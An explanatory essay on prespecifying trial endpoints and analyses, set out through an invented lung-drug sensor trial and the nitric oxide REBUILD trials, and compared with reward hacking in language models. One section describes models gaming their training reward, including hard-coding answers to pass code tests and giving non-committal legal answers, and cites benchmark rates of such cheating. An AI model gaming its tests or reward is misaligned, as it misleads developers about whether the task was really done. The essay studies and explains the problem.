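# Prespecification of endpoints and analyses as a guard against proxy exploitation

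## Endpoints, proxies and the two ways a measure misleads

Prespecification means writing down, before anyone can see a study's results, what the study will measure, how its investigators will analyse the measurements, and what result will count as success. The record is dated, so readers can later compare the published result with it. Prespecification is most developed in drug trials, where regulators expect it and it can determine whether a company has a product to sell.

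Prespecification exists because there is rarely one obvious way to measure what investigators care about. They have to choose a measure, and that choice can introduce errors, some of which make the results look better than they are. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem, because they train models to raise a score that can rise without the model getting any better at the intended task. Whether prespecification could help them depends on exactly which problems it addresses, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

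### A lung drug and a wrist sensor

Suppose a company has a new drug for a lung disease that leaves patients breathless after one flight of stairs. The patients want to breathe more easily and get through the day. The company recruits 150 of them, randomly assigns each to the drug or a placebo, and has them all wear a motion sensor on the wrist for sixteen weeks. Software turns the recordings into a daily count of active minutes, defined as minutes of at least moderate movement.

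The change in that count over the sixteen weeks is the trial's endpoint, the quantity measured in each patient to judge the treatment. An endpoint needs a precise definition. According to the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), such a definition typically covers the type of assessment, its timing, the tools used and, where needed, how to combine several readings from one patient. "Active minutes" alone is therefore not yet an endpoint, because it doesn't specify how brisk the activity in a minute has to be or how to handle a week when a patient doesn't wear the sensor.

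Most trials measure many outcomes but are judged by the primary endpoint, which is one outcome or a small declared set. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug companies, ranks below it secondary endpoints, which can add to a favourable verdict, and exploratory endpoints, which generally support no conclusions.

Active minutes are also a proxy, a measure that takes the place of the thing one cares about. In medicine, a proxy that replaces a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive is called a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates vary in how much evidence supports them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate "validated" only when clinical data strongly indicate that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A lower grade, "reasonably likely", is for surrogates with a good rationale but too little data.

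One could object that moving about is itself a way of functioning, so that active minutes are hardly a proxy. But a wrist sensor registers the acceleration of a wrist. The step from there to "this patient can do more" is an inference, and it can fail. *Evaluation of Wrist Accelerometer Cut-Points for Classifying Physical Activity Intensity in Youth* tested published thresholds on a fresh sample of young people. Truly sedentary activities aside, the thresholds gave the wrong intensity 40 to 60% of the time, and they consistently put light tasks with a lot of arm movement in the moderate-to-vigorous class. (Lung patients in their sixties are a different population, and other software might do better.)

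A real trial closely resembles the invented one. Nathan, Rajicic and colleagues (2024), in *Inhaled Nitric Oxide in Fibrotic Lung Disease*, gave 145 patients on supplemental oxygen either nitric oxide or a placebo. The primary outcome was the change in moderate-to-vigorous activity. After sixteen weeks, this activity had fallen by 9.2 minutes a day in the nitric oxide group and by 3.7 in the placebo group. The nitric oxide group did worse by 5.5 minutes a day, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

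"Easily" needs a definition, because the averages of two groups of patients will always differ at least slightly. Statisticians use the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. For nitric oxide the p-value was 0.265, so about a quarter of such trials of a useless treatment would show a difference at least that large, in one direction or the other. By convention, investigators claim an effect only when the p-value is below 0.05.

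The convention tolerates a known rate of false positives, meaning findings of an effect where none exists. A useless drug has a 1 in 20 chance of producing one. The FDA cares mostly about the half that favour the drug, a 1 in 40 chance. The probability that a given positive finding is wrong also depends on how many of the drugs under test work, so neither figure measures it. Both figures apply only to a single test of a single endpoint.

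### How a language model learns from a score

A language model writes text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. After it has learned from a very large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A board game's rules define the score, but no such score exists for a helpful reply or a good summary. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress that developers must therefore build one from data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual ways to build one. Developers can fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, have another AI judge the answers, or write a program that checks a final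 answer or runs tests on code. In each case the score is the training reward, and it is a proxy in the same sense as the count of active minutes.

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training reward in ways its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the example of coding models that are meant to write code that works in general but sometimes write hard-coded answers that pass the automatic tests. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions with a reward that depended on surface features of the text and did not penalize non-committal answers. Training made the model's answers longer, heavier with citations and jargon, and persistently non-committal. The paper also proves that non-committal answers are optimal under any reward of that kind,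 so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training procedure.

How often this happens varies widely between current models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a benchmark of reward hacking in late 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

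### Selection and optimization

Suppose the lung drug in the wrist-sensor trial has no effect. After the sixteen weeks of recording, a company analyst computes the average number of active minutes per day and finds no difference between the groups. The analyst then tries minutes before noon, minutes on the best day of each week, the share of days above thirty minutes, the longest unbroken spell of activity, and so on, for ten summaries in all. Nine show no difference. The longest unbroken spell favours the drug, with a p-value of 0.03, and the company announces that its drug helps patients keep going for longer.

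Every number in the announcement is correct, but a reader who thinks this was the only test will assume too low an error rate. They will think a useless drug had a 1 in 40 chance of looking this good. With ten independent endpoints, the FDA puts the chance of at least one such success at about 22%. The true figure here would be lower, because ten summaries of the same recordings overlap a good deal, but it would still be above 1 in 40. An FDA podcast compares this to rain. If there is a 10% chance of rain today and another 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one of the two days is close to 20%.

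This is selection, in which people look at many measures or analyses and report the one with the most favourable result. Once the longest spell has come out well, it is easy to think of reasons why it was the better measure all along, such as that patients care more about reaching the shops without stopping than about their daily average. The analyst may sincerely believe these reasons. Even with a single endpoint, the analyst can choose among time points, doses and subgroups of patients. The Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, describes how investigators can also change the outcomes afterwards, by making a disappointing primary outcome a secondary one or adding a new outcome because its result happened to be favourable.

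The nitric oxide trials show how a favourable early result can fail to hold up. In an earlier trial with 44 patients and several exploratory endpoints, the treated group was ahead by about 12 minutes of activity a day. The larger trial made activity its primary endpoint and found no benefit. Bellerophon, the company behind the treatment, acknowledged that the result did not match the "exploratory" study. Selection among endpoints may have contributed to the discrepancy, but small trials can also produce large differences by chance. Nakahara, Hirao and colleagues (2026), in *Inhaled nitric oxide in fibrotic and advanced interstitial lung disease*, also point out that patients in the larger trial were older and less often had high blood pressure in the lungs. Their pooled analysis of activity found no significant benefit, but the confidence interval was too wide to rule one out.

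In another version of the example, the invented drug does have an effect, which is to make people restless. Patients fidget through dinner and get up at night to pace the hall. The company has acted properly. It chose average daily active minutes as its endpoint before the trial began, and it reports that result, an increase of fifteen minutes with a p-value of 0.001. A second trial would find the same increase, but the patients are as breathless as before and sleep worse.

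The case is invented but plausible. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for theophylline, a drug for asthma and chronic lung disease, lists restlessness and fine muscle tremors among the reported reactions. Sensors can pick up this kind of restlessness. Janno, Holi and colleagues (2008), in *Neuroleptic-induced movement disorders in a naturalistic schizophrenia population*, cite a study in which wrist sensors recorded more movement over two days in 16 patients with akathisia, a restlessness that antipsychotic drugs can cause, than in 16 patients without it. But in their own more mixed group of 99 patients, total movement at the ankle had separated restless patients from the others rather poorly. One would have to test whether a particular drug would produce misleading readings on a particular sensor.

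We call it optimization when something raises a fixed measure without improving what the measure stands for. The term fits a drug's side effect better when we consider the whole development programme, because a company that tries a hundred compounds and keeps those with the highest activity counts will keep the ones that cause fidgeting along with any that help. It applies literally to language models, because training repeatedly changes the model in whatever direction raised the score, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial.

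Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) interprets earlier research as showing that the gap between score and true quality widens as pressure on the score grows, and that this gap comes from the proxy rather than the intentions of the person or system optimizing it.

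Selection and optimization can produce the same headline result ("active minutes up, p below 0.05"). If the result came from selection, there was never an effect on the measure, and a new trial of the same endpoint will usually expose the mistake. Under optimization, the effect on the measure is real, but the measure no longer tracks the patient's health. A new trial with the same sensor then adds confidence to the wrong conclusion.

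### What a commitment made in advance can reach

Prespecification addresses selection. Suppose the company had recorded, before the first patient enrolled, that it would judge the drug by the change in average daily active minutes from the start to week sixteen, in all patients assigned to either group, with one test at the 5% level. It could still compute and publish the other nine summaries. But readers would know that the average was the confirmatory analysis and that the longest unbroken spell was exploratory and would need testing in a later trial. The error rate would again be the one readers assume. In practice, sponsors make this commitment by registering the trial publicly and writing a detailed analysis plan, which the FDA says should not change once the analysts know who received which treatment.

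The trial of the restless drug meets all of these requirements. The company put the endpoint on record and ran the test it had promised, and the p-value is valid. But prespecification constrains only the people who analyse the trial, not the drug's effect on patients' wrist movements. Reward hacking raises the same doubt more sharply, because developers generally choose a grader before they start a training run, and models still hack it.

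Prespecification may still be useful against optimization, because a company can commit to more than one measure. Nathan and colleagues included a six-minute walking test and patients' own reports as secondary outcomes, and a drug that made patients restless might well show no gain on either. Having promised those results in advance, the company could not quietly drop them while advertising the active minutes. The harder question is whether such commitments can catch a proxy that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, and whether they still can when the test subject is a model that training has optimized against its score many thousands of times. Answering it requires evidence from both fields.

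## How a trial fixes its endpoint and analysis in advance

A drug company commits to its endpoint and analysis in stages. It starts with an outline of the trial and ends with instructions detailed enough for an outside statistician to run the analysis. It must finish these instructions before its analysts learn which patients received the drug. The main rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators from different regions agree on common standards. Its guideline on trial statistics, E9, appeared in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's journal of official notices.

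The scheme depends on blinding. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who treat and assess them know who is taking the drug and who the placebo. Company staff can therefore watch the data come in, and notice that sensors keep failing or patients are dropping out, without learning whether the drug works. Until unblinding, they can fix such problems without knowing which fix would make the drug look better.

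### From protocol to report

The company with the lung drug and the wrist sensor would go through seven steps.

| Step | What it fixes | Who can see it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The question, the primary endpoint, the number of patients, the main analysis | The company, investigators, ethics committees and regulators; sometimes the public | Any of it, through a dated amendment |
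| Public registration, before the first patient | A short version of the endpoints and their timing | Anyone | The entry, although the registry's archive keeps the old versions |
| Statistical analysis plan | Each calculation, including which patients count and what to do about missing readings | The company and regulators; sometimes the public | Details, until unblinding |
| Blind review of the data | Exclusions, outliers and other loose ends | Statisticians without the treatment codes | The analysis plan, and the protocol by amendment |
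| Database lock | The data | The company's data staff | Nothing, short of a documented correction |
| Unblinding | The date after which no new analysis is confirmatory | The analysts first, then the company | Exploratory analyses only |
| Report | The result and the account of how the company reached it | Regulators, and readers of any publication | The interpretation |

The protocol has to set the primary endpoint early because the company uses it to calculate how many patients it needs. Under E9 the definition must be exact, and even "mortality" is too vague. Investigators could compare the share of patients alive after a year or survival times over the whole follow-up period, and a drug that delays deaths by a few months might succeed on one measure and fail on the other.

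Registration matters because protocols can stay confidential for years. According to *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026), the registry entry is often the only public record of what a trial's investigators planned. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, dates from 1997. According to the Catalog of Bias, medical journal editors called in 2005 for registration to be a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) explains that the editors' group, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), counts a trial as prospectively registered only if it was entered in one of 22 accepted registries on or before the day the first participant enrolled.

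The statistical analysis plan is longer and more technical than either document. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), which updates E9, calls for enough detail that a third party could replicate the analysis precisely. E9 lets the company finish the plan at any time before it breaks the blind, but *Caveat emptor* (Li, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, 2018) recommends finishing it before the first participant is randomised, and making it public. The later deadline is reasonable as long as the blind holds. In an open-label trial, where everyone knows which treatment each participant is getting, investigators may have a fair idea of the results long before the formal analysis, so the case for the earlier deadline is much stronger.

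In a blind review, which takes place after the last patient's last measurement, statisticians examine the data without knowing who received which treatment. Suppose one patient's sensor has recorded 400 active minutes a day. She may have taken up farm work, or her dog may have worn the sensor for a week. If the statisticians knew that she was on the drug, they might lean slightly towards keeping her readings. Blinding prevents them from knowing which decision would help the company. Under E9, they can also use the review to decide how to transform the data, or to adjust for a patient characteristic that other research has recently shown to matter. Anyone who has already seen results by treatment group must not take part.

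But the review depends on the statistician not knowing who received which treatment. If the lung drug makes people restless, a statistician could guess who was taking it from recordings that show pacing at 3 a.m. E9 recommends special care when a treatment's effects may show in the data, but it's hard to see how care could fully solve the problem when the revealing recordings are also the primary endpoint.

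Analysts receive the treatment codes only after the database is locked, so no one can edit a reading after learning which treatment the patient received. E9 calls for formal records of when the company finalised its analysis plan and when it broke the blind, so that an inspector can check that the plan came first. The final report must account for every patient who entered the trial and explain each departure from the plan. Only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

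### What a complete endpoint contains

All this paperwork achieves little if the registered endpoint is vague. In 2011 Deborah Zarin and colleagues proposed that an endpoint has five parts, and their list has since shaped the rules of ClinicalTrials.gov and SPIRIT 2025, the current guideline on what a protocol should contain. For the lung drug, the five might read as follows:

- **Domain**, the thing of interest: physical activity.
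- **Instrument**: a wrist sensor of a named model, with a stated threshold for an active minute.
- **Metric**, the value taken from each patient: the change in daily active minutes since the start of the trial.
- **Method of aggregation**, which turns patients' values into a figure for the group: the mean.
- **Time point**: week sixteen.

If the company had registered only "physical activity, 16 weeks", it could have counted active minutes or steps. For each patient, it could have used the value at week 16, the change since the start, or the percentage change. It could then have compared the two groups' means or the shares of patients who passed some threshold. These choices give twelve possible endpoints (2 × 3 × 2), all of which match the entry.

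Real entries leave at least as much room for choice. In *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss an entry that names a nine-question depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and "weeks 0, 4, 8, and 12". The entry meets the journal editors' current requirements, yet up to 27 different results would fit it. Ying and colleagues also revise the 2011 list by splitting the method of aggregation into two parts that describe the individual patient's value. One states whether the value is continuous or categorical, and the other states the cutoff, if any. The group average then belongs to the analysis rather than the endpoint. The change mostly tidies the list, but naming the cutoff separately makes it harder to leave out, which matters because a cutoff is easy to choose after looking at the data.

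Li and colleagues gathered every source they could find on 21 trials of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and looked only at pain intensity about eight weeks in. Across the trials, 8 instruments, 2 metrics and 39 methods of aggregation had been combined to define 119 distinct outcomes. Different choices about which patients to include and how to fill in missing data raised the number of results to 287. Pooling the most favourable result from each trial could lead to a different conclusion about whether gabapentin works than pooling the least favourable.

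Li and colleagues also quote a Pfizer study of the painkiller celecoxib, which used an activity sensor, as an example of cherry-picking. Its investigators compared several measures and reported that one combination separated drug from placebo much better than pain scores alone. It counted a patient as a responder if pain improved by 20% or activity by 10%. The criticism may be a little harsh, since finding out which measure responds best is a reasonable aim for an exploratory study. But the responder measure would need a new trial before anyone could treat its larger difference as evidence about celecoxib.

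Registry entries often define primary outcomes vaguely. Stoll, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, examined 87 registered trials from the first months of the pandemic and found that 47 had fully defined all their primary outcomes. The test was fairly lenient, requiring only how and when the investigators would measure each outcome. Older figures in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* (2014) are similar. About 58% of primary outcomes registered in 2012 named a specific measure with a usable time frame, up from 38% a few years earlier. One record listed 52 primary outcomes, which largely defeats the purpose of designating an outcome as primary.

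### When patients stop taking the drug

Some patients will stop taking the drug because it makes them ill. Others will get worse and need rescue medicine, an extra treatment that their doctor gives because the assigned one isn't enough. These patients may still be wearing their sensors at week sixteen, but even a complete endpoint doesn't settle how to interpret their readings as evidence about the drug.

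ICH's 2019 addendum deals with this through the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect that the trial aims to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments being compared, the patients, the endpoint and the summary used to compare groups. It also specifies how to handle "intercurrent events", such as stopping the drug, taking rescue medicine or dying, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists.

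Suppose 75 patients receive the lung drug. Sixty take it throughout, and each ends up 10 active minutes a day above where they started. The other fifteen stop in week six because of nausea. At that point each is 5 minutes up, but by week sixteen each is 10 minutes down. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no placebo patient changes at all or stops treatment. ICH describes five strategies, and they give different answers:

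| Strategy | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What happens to patients who start on this drug, whether or not they stay on it? | +6 minutes |
| While on treatment | What does it do for as long as they take it? | +9 minutes |
| Hypothetical | What would have happened if nobody had stopped? | +10 minutes, if those who stopped would have done as well as the rest |
| Composite | How many stay on it and gain at least 5 minutes? | 80% of patients, against none on placebo |
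| Principal stratum | What does it do for people who can tolerate it? | +10 minutes |

The first figure is the average over all 75 patients at week sixteen, (60 × 10 − 15 × 10) / 75. The second replaces the fifteen losses with the 5-minute gains those patients had when they stopped. The last looks easy to calculate here only because every placebo patient is alike. In a real trial, the company would have to compare patients who tolerate the drug with placebo patients who would have tolerated it, and nobody knows which placebo patients those are.

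Each row is the answer to a sensible question, so a company that chose at the end could reasonably defend reporting 10 minutes instead of 6. ICH therefore wants companies to settle the estimand before they design the trial. The choice also determines which data to collect. Under the treatment policy strategy, the fifteen patients must keep wearing their sensors after they stop the drug. If the company sends them home in week six, it has no week-sixteen readings for them and must fill the gap with untestable assumptions.

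ICH considers some strategies better suited to certain events than others. It is wary of asking how patients who stopped treatment because of side effects would have done had they continued, because being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the drug doesn't help them. With rescue medicine, however, it can be useful to ask what would have happened if none had been available. If many placebo patients get worse and their doctors give them steroids, the steroids may narrow the gap between the groups and make a good drug look weak. But regulators often find the treatment policy strategy easier to accept, because it uses patients' readings as they are and needs fewer assumptions. A company that uses it can also report how many patients in each group needed rescue, which would reveal if steroids had boosted the placebo group's results.

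### Why one endpoint is primary

An estimand gives one result a definite meaning, but a trial can produce dozens of results, and each extra test gives a useless drug another 5% chance of a false positive. If there are *k* independent endpoints, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

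This comes to 23% for 5 endpoints, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. The FDA's figure for ten endpoints is lower, at 22%, because the FDA counts only errors in the drug's favour. Counted that way, 20 endpoints give 40%. Overlap between endpoints lowers these numbers, as it did for the ten summaries of the sensor recordings.

Naming one primary endpoint is the simplest way to avoid the extra false positives that come from testing several. The trial's conclusion then depends on a single test, which can use the full 5% significance level. E9 recommends generally having only one primary variable, the one that gives the most clinically relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main question.

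For some diseases, regulators want to see an effect on two features before they will call a drug effective. The FDA gives the example of migraine, where a trial may have to show that the drug relieves both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring both results doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because the trial can still succeed in only one way, but it does make a working drug more likely to fail. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. A trial can also combine several events into one endpoint, as heart trials do when they measure the time to a patient's first heart attack, stroke or death.

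The false-positive problem returns when success on any one of several endpoints would do. A burn treatment might speed healing or reduce scarring, and either would be worth having. The company must then divide its 5% among the endpoints or put them in order. Suppose the lung trial has three such endpoints, with these p-values:

- active minutes, 0.030
- six-minute walking test, 0.012
- breathlessness questionnaire, 0.200

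The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of endpoints, here three, so each p-value has to be below 0.0167. Only the walking test succeeds. However much the endpoints overlap, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, because three chances of 1.67% can't add up to more than that. The Holm procedure refines this rather strict method by holding the smallest p-value to 0.0167, the next to 0.025 and the largest to 0.05, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same result here, since the second-smallest p-value, 0.030, is above 0.025.

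In fixed-sequence testing, a trial tests its endpoints in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. If the company had listed active minutes first, then the walking test, then breathlessness, the first two would succeed and the third would fail. This method needs no further correction, because the company can't make a false claim without passing the test for the first endpoint on the list that the drug does nothing for. Its chance of passing that test is only 5%.

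But if the company had listed breathlessness first, that test would have failed and the company could have claimed nothing, even for the walking test. In an example from the FDA, the first p-value is 0.59, so the second result can't support a claim even though its p-value is 0.001. Ignoring the first result would bring back the inflated error rate that testing in sequence is meant to prevent.

The same three p-values support one claim under Bonferroni, two under one testing sequence and none under another. Any of these methods controls the error rate if the company picks it in advance. If the company picks the method after seeing the p-values, it can select the one that gives the result it wants, just as it could have done with the endpoints.

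### Changing the plan

Trials can run for years, and companies often have good reasons to change them. E9 allows a change if the company sets it out in an amendment, explains it, works out its statistical consequences and makes it without breaking the blind. The last condition matters most, because a company that doesn't know how the two groups are doing can't choose the change that favours its drug, except by luck. Under E9, redefining the primary endpoint after unblinding is "almost always" unacceptable because the bias this adds is hard to assess.

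The number of patients can reasonably be changed while the data are still blinded. Suppose the company assumed that patients' changes in activity would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 minutes, and recruited 150 people on that basis. Halfway through, it pools the recordings from both groups and finds a standard deviation of 25. The number of patients needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the company now needs about 235. It learns practically nothing from the pooled recordings about whether the drug works.

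Changing the primary endpoint is more delicate, but the same rule can cover it. ACTT-1, a US government trial of remdesivir against Covid-19, began in early 2020 with patients' condition on day 15, measured on an eight-category scale, as its primary endpoint. Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that the illness could last longer than the planners had assumed, so day 15 might be too early to see a benefit. Statisticians who didn't know which patients had received remdesivir proposed using time to recovery instead, and the original endpoint became a secondary one. Remdesivir did better than placebo on both endpoints, so the change didn't determine the trial's conclusion.

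An outsider can see from the registry's archive when an entry changed and from the amendment why, though many changes come without an explanation. To believe that the people who made the change had seen no results, the outsider has to rely largely on trust in the trial's procedures. Such changes are common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a primary outcome between registration and publication.

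One might object that this caution is wasteful. By the middle of a trial, the investigators could know more about the drug than anyone else, yet the rules forbid them to act on that knowledge. They may be giving patients a dose that clearly doesn't work, or measuring the wrong symptom.

The company can also plan adaptations in advance. The protocol can provide for an interim analysis and state what result would stop the trial early, with stricter thresholds to account for the extra looks at the data. In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the interim data. It sees the results by treatment group, while the investigators learn only whether to continue, stop or modify the trial. E9 also allows an unplanned interim analysis, provided the company writes the amendment before anyone sees the treatment comparison. The protocol can also leave some details, such as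 how to deal with irregular data, to be decided in the blind review.

That handles the kinds of surprise the company could foresee, but it doesn't help much when the investigators discover something nobody had thought of, such as a benefit confined to patients with one form of the disease. They can publish the finding as exploratory, but under E9 a claim based only on an exploratory subgroup is unlikely to be accepted, so they need another trial. The delay is bad for patients who are ill now. Regulators are willing to impose it because a promising early result can fail in a larger trial, as happened in the nitric oxide programme.

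## Freezing an endpoint that software computes

Even with all five parts of the lung drug's endpoint filled in, two statisticians could follow its definition and get different numbers. The sensor records only acceleration, many times a second, and software reduces weeks of those readings to one number per patient.

### From acceleration to one number per patient

The first choices are the device and its firmware, the software built into it, which determine how often it takes a reading and how it filters out vibration. Different devices can record different results for the same day, so companies test them against each other. Pfizer's *Statistical Analysis Plan* (2023) for one such study compares a wristband "and associated algorithms" with a rival device on physical activity and wear time.

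Next, an algorithm sums the acceleration into a count for each minute, and cut-offs sort the minutes by intensity. In one common scheme, a minute is moderate from 2,020 counts and vigorous from 6,000, so a minute with 2,019 counts is light and adds nothing to the total. This matters for breathless patients, who may spend much of their effort close to the 2,020 cut-off.

Then there are the hours when the patient isn't wearing the sensor. Suppose a patient averaged 18 active minutes a day at the start of the trial, when she wore the sensor all day, every day. Her final week is patchier:

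| Day | Hours worn | Active minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14 | 22 |
| Tuesday | 15 | 18 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 4 |
| Thursday | 13 | 20 |
| Friday | 9 | 10 |
| Saturday | 0 | none recorded |
| Sunday | 14 | 30 |

If only days with at least ten hours of wear count, she averages 22.5 minutes and has gained 4.5. With an eight-hour minimum, she has gained 2. If any day with some wear counts, she has lost 0.7, and if Saturday counts as zero, she has lost 3.1. A rule that requires five days of at least ten hours gives her no result, and the company must then decide how to fill the gap. None of these rules is unreasonable. Counting Saturday as zero is about right if she spent the day in bed, but badly wrong if she took the sensor off to go swimming.

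Here is a modest list of options for someone who already has the recordings:

| Step | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm version | Old or new | 2 |
| Intensity cut-off | Three published values | 3 |
| Minutes that count | All, or only those in spells of ten minutes or more | 2 |
| When the sensor counts as off | After 60 or 90 motionless minutes | 2 |
| Valid day | At least 8 or 10 hours of wear | 2 |
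| Valid week | At least 4 or 5 valid days | 2 |
| Averaging window | The last 7 or 14 days | 2 |
| Patients without a valid result | Leave out, carry the last value forward, or estimate with a model | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 576 ways to calculate the endpoint. The endpoint's definition sets the cut-off, which leaves 192. Many of these would give nearly identical results, but an analyst who has a p-value of 0.07 and wants one below 0.05 would still have plenty of alternatives to try, and each change would sound like a technicality.

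### What the plan has to lock

The analysis plan therefore has to identify the calculation itself. A version number helps, but vendors sometimes change software without changing the number. A hash, a short string computed from a file, is safer because changing even one character of the file changes the hash. If the company records the hash of its code in the plan, an inspector can later confirm that the company ran the same code. If the algorithm is a trained model, the company also needs to record a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

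The plan also needs to specify the order of the steps, because it can change the result. Suppose a patient has four valid days in one week, averaging 22.5 minutes, and seven in the next, averaging 15. Averaging the two weekly figures gives 18.8 minutes, while averaging all eleven days gives 17.7. The plan needs to include quality rules as well, such as what to do with a sensor that has drifted out of calibration.

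The company has to settle the device, firmware and sampling rate before the first patient enrols, because it can't repeat the recordings. It could leave the cut-offs and wear rules until just before unblinding, as long as the blind holds, but it has little reason to wait.

If the vendor releases a new algorithm in week ten that counts 10% more active minutes in the same movement, a patient who does 20 minutes at both the start and end of the trial will appear to gain 2. Since the trial is randomised, this should happen about equally in both groups, so it mostly adds noise. The worse problem is that the company then has two versions of its result and can pick one. It should specify in the plan beforehand either that it will use the old version to the end, or that it will rerun every recording through the new one before unblinding, under a dated amendment. The second option works only if the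 company has kept the raw recordings and not just the vendor's daily totals. Rerunning can't correct for a firmware update that changes the recordings themselves, so the company should turn off automatic updates on the devices.

### How activity became the endpoint for nitric oxide

The nitric oxide programme shows how a sensor measure can go from one of many outcomes to the one that decides a trial. It had three stages, all under one registration:

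| Stage | Patients (drug / placebo) | Blinded treatment | Role of moderate-to-vigorous activity | Result for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 23 / 18 | 8 weeks | One of several endpoints | 34% better than placebo |
| Second cohort | 30 / 14 | 16 weeks | Exploratory, but already the choice for phase 3 | 12.3 minutes a day better |
| REBUILD (phase 3) | 75 / 70 | 16 weeks | Sole primary endpoint | 5.5 minutes a day worse |

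A company statement on TMCnet (2018), issued before the first results, listed exercise capacity, oxygen saturation, heart function and activity monitoring among the endpoints. Dalabih and George (2021), two physicians who summarised the published trial, say it aimed to find the best endpoint for phase 3. Of the activity measures, moderate-to-vigorous activity showed the largest difference. Walking distance and oxygenation showed no significant difference.

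Bellerophon (2019) announced on 8 April that the FDA had agreed to moderate-to-vigorous activity as the phase 3 primary endpoint, based on these data and the treatment's safety record. Nothing about this was improper, but the evidence was thin, partly because of choices like those in the table of options.

Bellerophon first reported p-values of 0.04 for moderate-to-vigorous activity and 0.05 for overall activity. In Dalabih and George's summary of the later paper, the same comparisons have p-values of 0.02 and 0.06. The patients were the same, so presumably the data cleaning or the analysis had changed. The shifts are small and in opposite directions. A Bonferroni correction for even three endpoints would set the threshold at 0.0167, and none of the four p-values is below it.

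It is also unclear how many patients the result covers. The Hospitalist, reporting a conference talk on the first cohort, says that 23.1% of the treated patients had a clinically significant improvement in moderate-to-vigorous activity and 38.5% had a clinically significant decline. These can't be simple shares of the 23 treated patients, because 5 of 23 is 21.7% and 6 of 23 is 26.1%. The only group of 23 or fewer that gives both figures is 13 patients, of whom 3 improved and 5 declined. In the placebo group of 18, the reported decline was 71.4%, which fits 7 or 14 patients but not 18. So the calculation seems to have left out ten of the treated patients, perhaps because they had too few valid recordings. If so, the rule for a valid recording excluded more than 40% of the treated group.

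The second cohort is the best evidence that the company hadn't simply picked a lucky endpoint. The company had publicly named moderate-to-vigorous activity as its next primary endpoint before the cohort's results came in, and the drug did well on it again. Inácio's *INOpulse Improves Physical Activity of ILD Patients at Risk of PH* reported a significant benefit of 14 minutes a day from the first analysis, and the published paper later gave 12.3. That result is hard to explain by the choice of endpoint, but it could still reflect the choice of how to calculate the endpoint, or chance, since only 14 patients were on placebo.

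REBUILD used the second cohort's dose and length of treatment. Bellerophon planned for 300 patients and cut the number to 140 in September 2022, without changing the endpoint. It said that the independent data monitoring committee had supported the cut after reviewing patients' activity at the start of the trial, their compliance and safety data. Nakahara and colleagues attributed the cut to slow recruitment, and both explanations could be true. Bellerophon maintained that the trial had more than a 90% chance of detecting a benefit, a figure it based on the phase 2 results. Relying on such results is risky when an endpoint was chosen because of a large early effect, since that effect may be partly luck. Given the spread that REBUILD found, the trial would have had roughly a 70% chance of reaching a p-value below 0.05 if the true benefit were 12 minutes.

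The result was still informative, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 15 minutes a day worse than placebo to about 5 minutes better, which excludes the 12-minute benefit seen in the second cohort. Bellerophon reported that the sensor's measure of overall activity slightly favoured the drug (p = 0.86), while its measure of moderate-to-vigorous activity favoured placebo. Both differences are probably noise, but without a prespecified endpoint the company could have emphasised the measure that favoured the drug. Instead, it stopped the trial and called the outcome conclusive.

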